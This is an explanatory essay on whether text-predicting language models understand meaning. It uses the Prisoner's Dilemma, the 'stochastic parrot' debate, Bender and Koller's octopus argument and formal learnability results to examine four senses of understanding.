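# Stochastic parrots and strategic games: whether text prediction yields understanding

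## Text prediction, strategic situations and the meanings of "understanding"

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict enormous quantities of text, and the resulting systems can answer questions, write programs and prove theorems. They can also play strategy games, in which a good move depends on what someone else will do.

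Researchers disagree about whether a system that predicts text understands anything. The best-known sceptical phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper and describes a language model as a device that joins word forms by probability, without reference to meaning. Others think that a system cannot predict text very well unless it models what the text is about, including the people in it and what they want. Games are useful for examining this disagreement because game theory lets us work out exactly which move is good and why.

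### How a model learns from text and produces it

Take the unfinished sentence "Both players defected, so each of them got one". A language model turns it into a row of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.6 for "point", 0.1 for "year", and tiny shares for tens of thousands of others. Whole texts need no further machinery. As Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

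Pr(x₁, …, xₘ) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · … · Pr(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

The first training stage, pretraining, repeats this step on existing text and penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step is the token that comes next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows this in the code of nanoGPT, a small public implementation, where the targets are the input text shifted by one token. Pretraining can therefore use a great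 deal of text, typically between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens according to *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on the use of such models in physics.

Minimising the loss amounts to making the training text as probable as possible under the model. The loss also has a floor, because text has some unpredictability of its own, known as its entropy. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the exact relation for texts of n tokens:

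n × loss = entropy of the text source + divergence of the model from that source

No reader can guess the result of a fair coin toss in a story more than half the time, so no model can reduce the entropy. Training reduces the divergence, which reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the source. A large part of the dispute is about how much a system must represent about the world to reduce the divergence.

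A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a program uses them to choose one. The program can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. Random draws are usually controlled by a number called the temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Suppose the next token is a move in a game, and the model gives 0.8 to D and 0.2 to C at temperature 1. The odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 2 they shrink to 2 to 1, and at temperature 0.5 they grow to 16 to 1. The program adds the chosen token to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer ends. With random draws, the same model in the same position can make different moves on different runs, so a single move is poor evidence of the model's probabilities. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large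 language models*, lists confusing a learned distribution with one sample from it among the common errors about these systems.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training changes this. In instruction fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, and a reward raises the probability of those that do well with human raters or on an automatic check. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says that fine-tuning imitates an expert's steps, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens any line of reasoning that ends in a correct answer. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the preferred post-training method for reasoning.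 Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same parameters that pretraining set. Lin argues against the common picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top.

Much of this later training goes into reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a word problem that asks how old John is if he is twice as old as Mary and she will be 10 in three years. A model that answers at once may combine "twice" and "10" and give 20. A reasoning model first writes that Mary is now 7, then that John is 14. The steps are tokens like any others, but once the model has written them, it can use them to predict what follows.

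Rewarding the final answer does not ensure that the steps are any good. Xiao and Zhu also give a solution of 2x + 4 = 10 that reaches the right answer, x = 3, through nonsensical steps. It halves the 10 to get 5, then subtracts 2.

The term "next-token predictor" accurately describes what a language model's network does at each step, and Lin accepts it. But Lin thinks it is a mistake to treat this as a complete description of what the finished system can do.

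### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A strategic situation, such as an auction, is one in which each party's best choice depends on what the others will do. Using a weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella is not strategic, since the rain does not respond to anybody's plans.

The prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in this field, dates to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of the two prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the familiar version, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. A suspect who keeps quiet cooperates with the other suspect,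 and one who testifies defects.

Researchers usually replace the prison sentences with points. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments that used the standard point values. They prompted the models to give some reasoning and then a single letter, C or D, so each move was itself predicted text. The two players choose at the same time and score as follows, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell.

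| Player 1's move | Player 2 plays C (cooperates) | Player 2 plays D (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| C (cooperates) | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| D (defects) | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Suppose the players meet only once. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives Player 1 the higher payoff in both cases, so it is Player 1's best response, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do.

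The same holds for any belief in between. Let p be the probability Player 1 assigns to Player 2 cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + p more, which is positive for every possible p.

Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The dilemma is that both players would be better off if they both cooperated, with 3 each instead of 1.

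As the calculation shows, a player can get the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma right without thinking about the opponent at all, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a test. Each player's payoff depends on what the other does, but the best choice does not, so the game is a limiting case of a strategic situation. If the payoff of 5 is lowered to 2 for both players and the other payoffs stay the same, defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, and cooperating is still worth 3p. Cooperation is then the better choice whenever p is above one half, so a player needs to estimate what the other will do. Repetition has a similar effect, since an opponent may punish a defection in later rounds.

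A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the agent called Random does this, cooperating half the time regardless of earlier moves.

### Four senses of "understanding"

A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). Respondents could choose which sense to apply, so part of the split is probably a disagreement about the word "understand". The computer scientist Andrew Ng observed in 2023 that there is no widely agreed test for real as opposed to apparent understanding (quoted in *Beyond World Models*, 2025).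 Agreement on a test would be surprising, because the word "understanding" refers to at least four different things.

Some people use "understanding" to mean reference, the connection between words and the things they are about. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle". Humans know what a tickle is because they have bodies, and understanding the word means connecting it to a sensation, not merely to another word. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) calls a connection to things beyond the model referential grounding, and distinguishes it from relational grounding, which concerns only how words or internal states relate to one another. For a game player, reference would mean that "five points" is about an actual score and "defect" is about an act that changes it. A model whose letter D causes a program to record a defection has some link of this sort. It is harder to say whether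 that link is enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, points out that models which act in the world do get feedback on their use of words, but mostly as more text.

Understanding can also mean grasping how concepts relate to one another, which a person shows by drawing the right inferences. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a similar view of meaning, called conceptual role theory. In one of its examples, people would still count a postage stamp as a stamp if it were made of glass, too small to see or only an online record, because what matters is its role in paying for a letter's delivery. People likewise reason fruitfully with f = ma while having only a dim idea of what force and mass ultimately are. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and absent for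 others, such as "justice".

A game player who understands in this inferential sense can work out what follows from a fact about the game, whether or not the points buy anything. If such a player learns that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator has fallen from 5 to 2, they conclude that cooperation is now the best response to cooperation, that the opponent can work this out too, and that a promise to cooperate is more credible than before.

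But a player might produce all these conclusions from stock phrases, so others look inside the system for a model that drives the output. This is usually called a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of some domain. It need not involve language. The psychologist Edward Tolman found in the 1940s that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim that a system has a world model. In the weak version, a researcher can read the state of the world off the system's internal activity. The strong version also requires that the representation be coherent, that the system use it, and that it carry over to new situations. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding in a related way, as the cognitive organisation that explains why a competence is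 robust, rather than as a feeling or competence alone.

In a game, this would mean having internal states that represent the payoffs and the opponent's likely move, and that affect the player's choice. A researcher could test this by finding the state that encodes "the other will probably cooperate" and changing it to "the other will probably defect". In the altered game, with a payoff of 2 in place of 5, a player who uses that state to choose well should switch from C to D. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the player should choose D both before and after the change, because D is best whatever the opponent does.

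The last meaning of "understanding" is felt, conscious understanding. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) isolate it by imagining a chatbot, Z, that does at least as well as humans on every test anyone can devise but seems to have no experience. People who think Z understands hold what Goldstein and Stanovsky call a functional definition, under which a system understands a task if it performs as well as a human expert. Those who disagree require experience as well. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson took this second view in 1949, when he refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt".

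A game player with conscious understanding would feel something when betrayed, or want the points, but its score need not show this. Finding an internal model in the player would not settle whether it has conscious understanding either. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that many theories of consciousness require a world model. A system could meet that requirement without being conscious.

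A model may understand in one of the four senses but not in another, and people in the debate often deny one kind of understanding while their opponents assert another. A critic who says that a model has never been tickled and a defender who says that it draws sound inferences about tickling may both be right. We therefore need to ask, for each sense separately, whether training on text produces that kind of understanding and whether play in a game could show it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ask whether their models are "stochastic parrots" and look for the answer in how the models play. But a model could have an internal picture of its opponent that a particular game doesn't require it to use, and it could also play well by recalling memorised examples instead of working out the move.

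## What the stochastic parrot image claims

The stochastic parrot first appeared in Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models had grown too big, and it discusses carbon emissions, undocumented data and prejudice at much greater length than meaning. The passage that describes the parrot fills about a page and makes several claims, some much easier to test than others.

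### The 2021 paper and its reception

The lead author, Emily Bender, is a linguist at the University of Washington. In Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, she recalls that Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, messaged her on Twitter to ask for papers on the possible downsides of ever larger models. Bender knew of none, but replied with five or six worries off the top of her head. About a day later she told Gebru that the list felt like the outline of a paper.

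Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one model, with an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also point out that the training text for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and that 67% of Reddit's American users in a 2016 survey were men. They recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document. They also warn that fluent text hides errors. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them".

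The paper became famous before it was presented. According to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*, a check before publication alarmed Google's managers, who suggested changes. Gebru refused and left in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been sacked. Google then suspended another author, Margaret Mitchell, and later dismissed her. She is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and is not the Mitchell of Mitchell and Krakauer. Bender's web page of press coverage, also called *Stochastic Parrots*, starts with articles from December 2020, three months before the conference.

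The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsafe AI for Education* that the paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2025, and that the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". The phrase also became an insult and a joke. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers. Bender took this as an attempt to make language models look better by making people look worse. A lecture slide in Bender (2025) shows the usual retort, where somebody asks how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself. She answers as a linguist that people always experience form and meaning together, which makes it hard for them to notice the difference.

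### Six claims in one image

Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They make six claims across this definition, the page that leads up to it and an earlier section on benchmarks.

| Claim | What the claim is about | Could an experiment count against it? |
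|---|---|---|
| The training data contain only form | The data, and what meaning is | Anyone can check the data. Whether a system can learn meaning from form depends partly on the definition of meaning |
| No communicative intent lies behind the text | What counts as intending something | Not without a prior view of intent |
| No model of the world lies behind the text | How the system works | Yes |
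| No model of the reader's mind lies behind the text | How the system works | Yes |
| The system joins forms haphazardly | How the system works | Yes |
| The reader supplies the coherence | Human readers, and what meaning is | Experiments can show how readily people find meaning in a text, but not whether it had any |

The argument starts from the idea that a language is a system of signs that each pair a form with a meaning. A model trained on text gets only the forms, so Bender and colleagues conclude that it has no access to the meanings. They described the data correctly for the models they discussed, which learned from strings of characters, but many newer models also train on images. In the interview with Costello, Bender conceded that a model may contain some mapping between text and images, though she thinks readers imagine a more extensive mapping than there is.

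The step from the data to the conclusion is harder to justify. It relies on a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for its story about an octopus, and whether it holds depends on what "meaning" means. Text contains no actual scores or prison cells, so the conclusion is plausible if meaning is reference. But text contains plenty of evidence about which statements follow from which, so anyone who thinks of meaning as inferential role, as Piantadosi and Hill do, will say that some of the meaning is in the data.

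People usually speak to communicate something to somebody. Bender and colleagues deny that a language model does this, and in a footnote they address the objection that developers can steer a model towards a chosen topic or style. They answer that steering is not intent, and that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This test is odd because a chatbot would pass it if a company accepted legal responsibility for every sentence the chatbot wrote, although nothing in the network had changed. The test concerns the system's social position, which no experiment on the network could settle. When a model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma writes that it will cooperate next time, an experimenter can measure how often it then does so. That measurement does not settle whether the model has made a promise,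 because a promise needs somebody who is answerable for it.

Bender and colleagues also deny that a model of the world or of the reader's mind lies behind the text. These denials look more like claims about how the machine works, but Bender and colleagues report no experiment on either. They infer both from their claims that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine has no ability to do so. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic who has often defended the parrot image, goes through the passage sentence by sentence and finds an easy rebuttal: much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with one another. Salvaggio replies that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic", meaning that the text preserves the form of this sharing without the intent.

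That may be right about intent, but it doesn't show that the system has no model of the reader. A detective can work out what a suspect believes without wanting to tell the suspect anything. Salvaggio also finds the denial of a reader model the hardest to accept, since a whole industry now adjusts its systems to suit an imagined reader. Strategic games are more relevant to this denial than to anything else in the passage, because a player usually has to anticipate the opponent.

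Salvaggio also notices that the sentence is about what the text is based on, not everything the system might contain. So a world model that the system never used would not refute the sentence.

The word "haphazardly" fits poorly in a definition that also mentions probabilities, because a system that gives 0.9 to the right next word is not behaving haphazardly in the ordinary sense. Bender explained in the interview with Costello that "stochastic" refers to the random draws, which let the system parrot its data without repeating them verbatim. Still, the phrase about stitching together observed sequences suggests that the system keeps a store of text fragments, and sympathetic writers sometimes describe such a store. In a deliberately simplified account of training, *In defense of stochastic parrots* describes the model recording its wrong guesses in a "statistical word ledger".

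No record of which words followed which sequences could be big enough to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five tokens, while the largest training sets hold about 10¹⁴ tokens. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but as sequences get longer, even the sensible ones soon outnumber those in the data, and a prompt of a few paragraphs has usually never occurred before. The older n-gram models, which Bender and colleagues distinguish from newer ones, looked back five words or fewer to avoid this problem. A current model takes in the whole prompt, so it has to calculate its probabilities from features that the prompt shares with other texts. It may do this crudely, by matching surface patterns, or it may work out the particular case, and experiments can help to tell which.

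Bender and colleagues introduce the parrot under the heading "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". When people read, they build a partial model of the writer and of what they and the writer both know, even if the writer is a stranger. They do the same with text from a machine. The paper's example is a GPT-3 output about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, with a fluent biography of the group's leader that includes dates, campaigns and a seat in parliament.

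People would find meaning in a text whether or not it had any, so the impression that it makes sense is good reason for distrust but not evidence that it lacks meaning. The paper's claim is conditional. If one side of an exchange has no meaning, the other side's sense of having understood it is an illusion. The other claims have to establish that one side has no meaning. Games give some protection against generous readers because a program adds up the points, so a sympathetic reading can't raise the score. It can still affect how people judge the explanations a model writes alongside its moves.

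### The evidence from benchmarks

The paper's experimental evidence concerns tests of language understanding. BERT, a Google model, had set records on several of them. Bender and colleagues argue that no actual understanding was taking place, and that studies could show this by removing spurious cues from the test data. In later slides, Bender identifies the studies as Niven and Kao (2019) and Le Bras and colleagues (2020).

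Niven and Kao gave BERT a claim and a reason for it, then had it choose which of two further statements connected them. BERT chose correctly 77% of the time, three points below untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct statements than in the wrong ones, so a system could do better than chance without reading the argument. When Niven and Kao added a reversed copy of each item, with the claim negated and the right and wrong answers swapped, these cues no longer helped and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

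Le Bras and colleagues used an algorithm to filter out examples that simple models could predict too easily, and scores on a well-known inference test dropped from 92% to 62%. Guessing among the test's three answers would score about 33%, so in this case much of the ability remained.

These results are strong evidence that the models of the time owed much of their success to unintended cues. They cannot establish that language models in general don't understand, since a later model might pass the corrected tests. To reach that general conclusion, Bender and colleagues need the argument that training data contain only form. If a model kept its score after the cues were removed, that would answer the experimental argument but not the argument from form. The experimental method is still useful, and it suits games because a researcher can change the payoffs, keep the familiar wording and see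 whether the model still finds the best response.

### How the authors read the phrase now

Bender now thinks the verb "to parrot" is a better guide to the metaphor than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. In the same October 2024 interview with Costello, she says the phrase does mean that a language model has no inner life. The 2021 definition doesn't mention experience, so this adds a claim about conscious understanding to the ones in the table. She also recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" with the passage in late 2020. Most people then used language models in transcription and translation systems, and few used them to write text.

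A few weeks later, Bender (2024) went further in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told her audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The remark is partly right about pretraining, which rewards predicting the next word in the text whether or not the text was true. But language models prove theorems, which a toy that answers at random doesn't do. The remark is also wrong about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes outputs more probable because they are correct.

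In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. She said that companies should not hide the data needed to check it, because without that data a good answer may show only how closely the system models its training text. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but thought that people could judge a system's understanding by probing how deep it goes.

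Bubeck also said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", and the 2021 paper says almost exactly the same about coherence. He was inviting people to try the systems, but Bender and her co-authors meant the point as a warning. That warning applies to his method, since a person chatting with an impressive system is just the kind of reader who supplies coherence. Bender's demand for open data is reasonable, but testers can also guard against memorised answers by inventing new problems. By the end of the evening, Bubeck was calling language models both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting.

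Some defenders of language models, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas in 2021, point out that Deafblind people form concepts with fewer senses than others have. Bender (2026) replies in lecture slides that Agüera y Arcas cannot show that models are like people, with inner lives and relationships, and that the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people. She may well be right that it is dehumanising, but the argument could still hold, because its conclusion is only that no particular sense is necessary for having concepts. A better reply is that Deafblind people touch the things their words are about, and a model trained only on text does not.

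Mitchell narrowed the phrase's scope in a March 2026 post denying that AI is a stochastic parrot. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, she distinguishes language models from AI systems, which do not count as stochastic parrots, and defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. Bender seems to apply it more broadly. In 2024 she described Google's AI Overviews, which put generated summaries above search results, as "a stochastic parrot thing". The phrase evidently still needed explaining in June 2026, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum ran an interview that Bender lists in *Media* as "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

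### Which version survives

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* identifies seven claims that people make when they call a language model a stochastic parrot. They range from the idea that the model is a table of which word tends to follow which, which the essay considers refuted, to the idea that machines lack a soul or something like it, which no evidence could refute. Another claim, between these two, is that reasoning requires being answerable to others. The essay accepts this as a coherent position, but about social standing rather than ability. It mainly objects that critics who lose the argument on one version can move to another without admitting it. That is fair, but defenders can also blur the versions by refuting the word-table claim and treating the others as refuted too.

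A reader commenting on the essay objects that the 2021 paper never equated the new models with word tables. The commenter reads Bender and her co-authors as making the weaker claim that a model only predicts the next token from what came before. The commenter thinks this claim was correct for pretraining but "no longer applies to models that have undergone post-training".

Post-training weakens some of the paper's premises because it adds human ratings, which carry information about what readers want, and automatic checks, which carry information about which answers are right. The training that the paper describes included neither. The claim that training never involves a listener is therefore no longer quite true, although a rater who picks the better of two answers does little of what a conversation partner does. A reward also doesn't create communicative intent by itself.

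Other writers keep the image but define it more precisely. Salvaggio takes it to mean "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". This definition doesn't deny that the systems have a world model, so good play in a game could not refute it. In *On Flocks* (2026), Salvaggio accepts that language models write code and quibbles with the words "without any reference to meaning", since media scholars define meaning differently from linguists. The essay also argues that serious criticism of these systems, over hidden labour, waste and lost accountability, never depended on their being useless.

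Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, also deny that better performance settles the matter. They criticise people who use the parrot image only to deflate hype, and those who revise their criticism as the models improve. They argue that the image, used "with mechanistic precision", specifies what people give up when they delegate thinking and who is harmed. Much of this concerns labour and teaching, and no game could test that part. But Ray and Guest also hold that statistical pattern-matching is replacing the iterative, grounded processes that make up thinking. A precise version of this claim about mechanism should predict particular failures, for instance in a game where the familiar wording suggests one move and the payoffs favour another.

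## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The claim that a system trained on form has no access to meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), the 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller on which the parrot passage relies. Bender and Koller argued that learning meaning from form alone is impossible in principle, so neither more text nor a larger network would help. A single workable way to learn meaning from text would refute them, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several.

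### The argument and the octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean marks on a page, pixels, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and "meaning" to mean a relation between form and something outside language. In the lecture *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) writes this relation as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I. Each pair joins an expression from E to a communicative intent from I, the thing a speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent from the expression and its context. Bender distinguishes the intent from the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it. "It's cold in here" has a standing meaning about temperature, but the person who says it may want you to shut the window.

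The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. A learner who has only form cannot work out what form is related to.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

The third line doesn't follow from the first two. Astronomers can work out what a star is made of from its light alone, because the star's composition leaves a trace in the light. Bender and Koller need to show that meaning leaves no usable trace of this kind in text, and their octopus story supports that claim.

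Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O manages small talk with A. When A describes a coconut catapult she has just invented, O has no idea what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea! Great job!", which would suit almost any invention. Then A says that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick, and asks what to do. O cannot help, because it would need to know what bears and sticks are and how a person could use a stick against a bear. Bender and Koller gave A's messages to GPT-2, which produced "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're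 not going to get away with this!" They conclude that O never learned meaning, and that A had made sense of its earlier replies by herself.

The story includes a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away and a claim that even its good replies have no meaning. The prediction now looks doubtful. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like A's, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus had also heard only two people talking, whereas language models are trained on text that includes survival manuals, so its failure may show only that its data were too limited. The story illustrates the claim about meaning but doesn't test it.

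In 2023 Bender offered a replacement thought experiment with ample text. A learner tries to learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time but only documents that are entirely in Thai and have no pictures. The learner might guess that recurring short sequences are grammatical endings, or look for the Thai translation of a familiar book. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work. The psychologist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 with a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He was building on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers in Chinese by following rules.

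The library is a better argument than the octopus, but it relies on our sense of what a person could do there, and people are very bad at extracting statistics from millions of pages. Computers have already done something similar to decoding Thai from a familiar book. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 experiment in which researchers aligned the word representations of text-based models across languages and could then translate without prior information about which words matched. The relations among Thai words evidently form a pattern rich enough for a system to match with the pattern in another language. A visitor who used this method would still need to know the other language already. Otherwise, she might learn which Thai sentences follow which without ever finding out that some are about rice.

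Bender also cites research showing that children can't learn a language just by hearing it on television or radio, and that they learn words faster when their caregivers attend to the same things they do. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show what a different kind of learner could do with a training set, which contains vastly more language than a child hears.

### What bare strings can reveal

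Bender and Koller applied the same reasoning to programming. They argued that a system that sees a great deal of source code, but never sees what any program does when it runs, cannot learn to do the work of a compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for the machine. Critics replied that programmers write tests. After the line `x = 3`, a programmer may write `assert x == 3`, and since people mostly write tests that pass, the text shows which expressions have the same value. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which shows that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

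Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such assertions. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, the text before and after it. The learner may put questions to an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

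The learner builds a representation of each expression from a finite number of the oracle's answers. A second procedure, which cannot query the oracle, takes the representations of two expressions and a context, and determines whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If it is right for every pair in every context, the system emulates the language.

Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible when each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals e, and records the position of the first that does. "2+2" and "4" have the same first match, so they get the same number. The search always ends because e is on the list and equals itself.

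The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with its context. Each program in the proof contains a number n, which the learner can see, and a constant M, whose value it does not know. A function called leq() returns True if n is less than M, and the learner has to decide whether leq() and True have the same value. Suppose it tries n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and the oracle answers "the same" each time. These answers fit both a language where M is infinite and one where M is 1,001, so the learner builds the same representations for both. But at n = 2,000, leq() is True in the first language and False in the second. However many questions the learner asks, M could lie just above the largest n it tried, so no procedure can emulate every language of this kind.

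The proof sets a high standard, because one error in one context counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known upper limit, a learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Most people would be satisfied with a learner that was right about every number anyone was likely to write. In other ways the proof makes the learner's task easier. The oracle answers any question perfectly, which no real collection of text does, and the theorems leave out meanings that change with the state of the world, such as what "that" refers to when somebody points. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar limit to apply.

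The impossibility result comes mostly from the difficulty of drawing a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many observations, rather than from the restriction to text. Someone who has played a thousand rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who always cooperated cannot tell whether the partner will defect in round 1,001, and having eyes and hands doesn't help. A grounded learner does better only if it has some other access to the answer, for instance by opening the interpreter and reading off M.

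The positive result does not fully support Bender and Koller's critics either. The learner represents "4" as a position in a list. This representation captures the equivalence of "4" and "2+2", and the same method works for other relations, such as entailment, but it does not connect "4" to four coconuts. Merrill and colleagues accept that if understanding means identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding cannot understand. A learner can therefore find out a good deal from strings about which expressions are equivalent, but whether that counts as learning meaning depends on Bender and Koller's first line of argument.

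### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reject that first line of argument. If a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, a learner can pick up much of what words mean without connecting them to anything outside language. A treaty stays in force after the paper it is written on burns. The phrase "king of San Francisco" refers to nobody, yet people can infer that he would live in the Presidio if he existed. "Morning star" and "evening star" were different concepts to people who did not know that both referred to Venus. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine meaning in such cases.

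Piantadosi and Hill also explain how these relations get into text. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, just as a physicist can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They compare this to a 1980 result in physics, which showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. The comparison makes their view plausible but doesn't prove it, since nobody has shown that text meets the conditions of that result. They think one can determine which meanings a model has only by examining its internal states, not its training data or design.

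Piantadosi and Hill's examples don't fully address Bender and Koller's definition, which covers what speakers intend as well as objects. "Justice" has no object to point at, but a person who demands justice still intends to communicate something. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intent separately. They say that a sentence has a kind of intent if an internal representation of its meaning produced it, and they think language models probably do some implicit planning of what to write.

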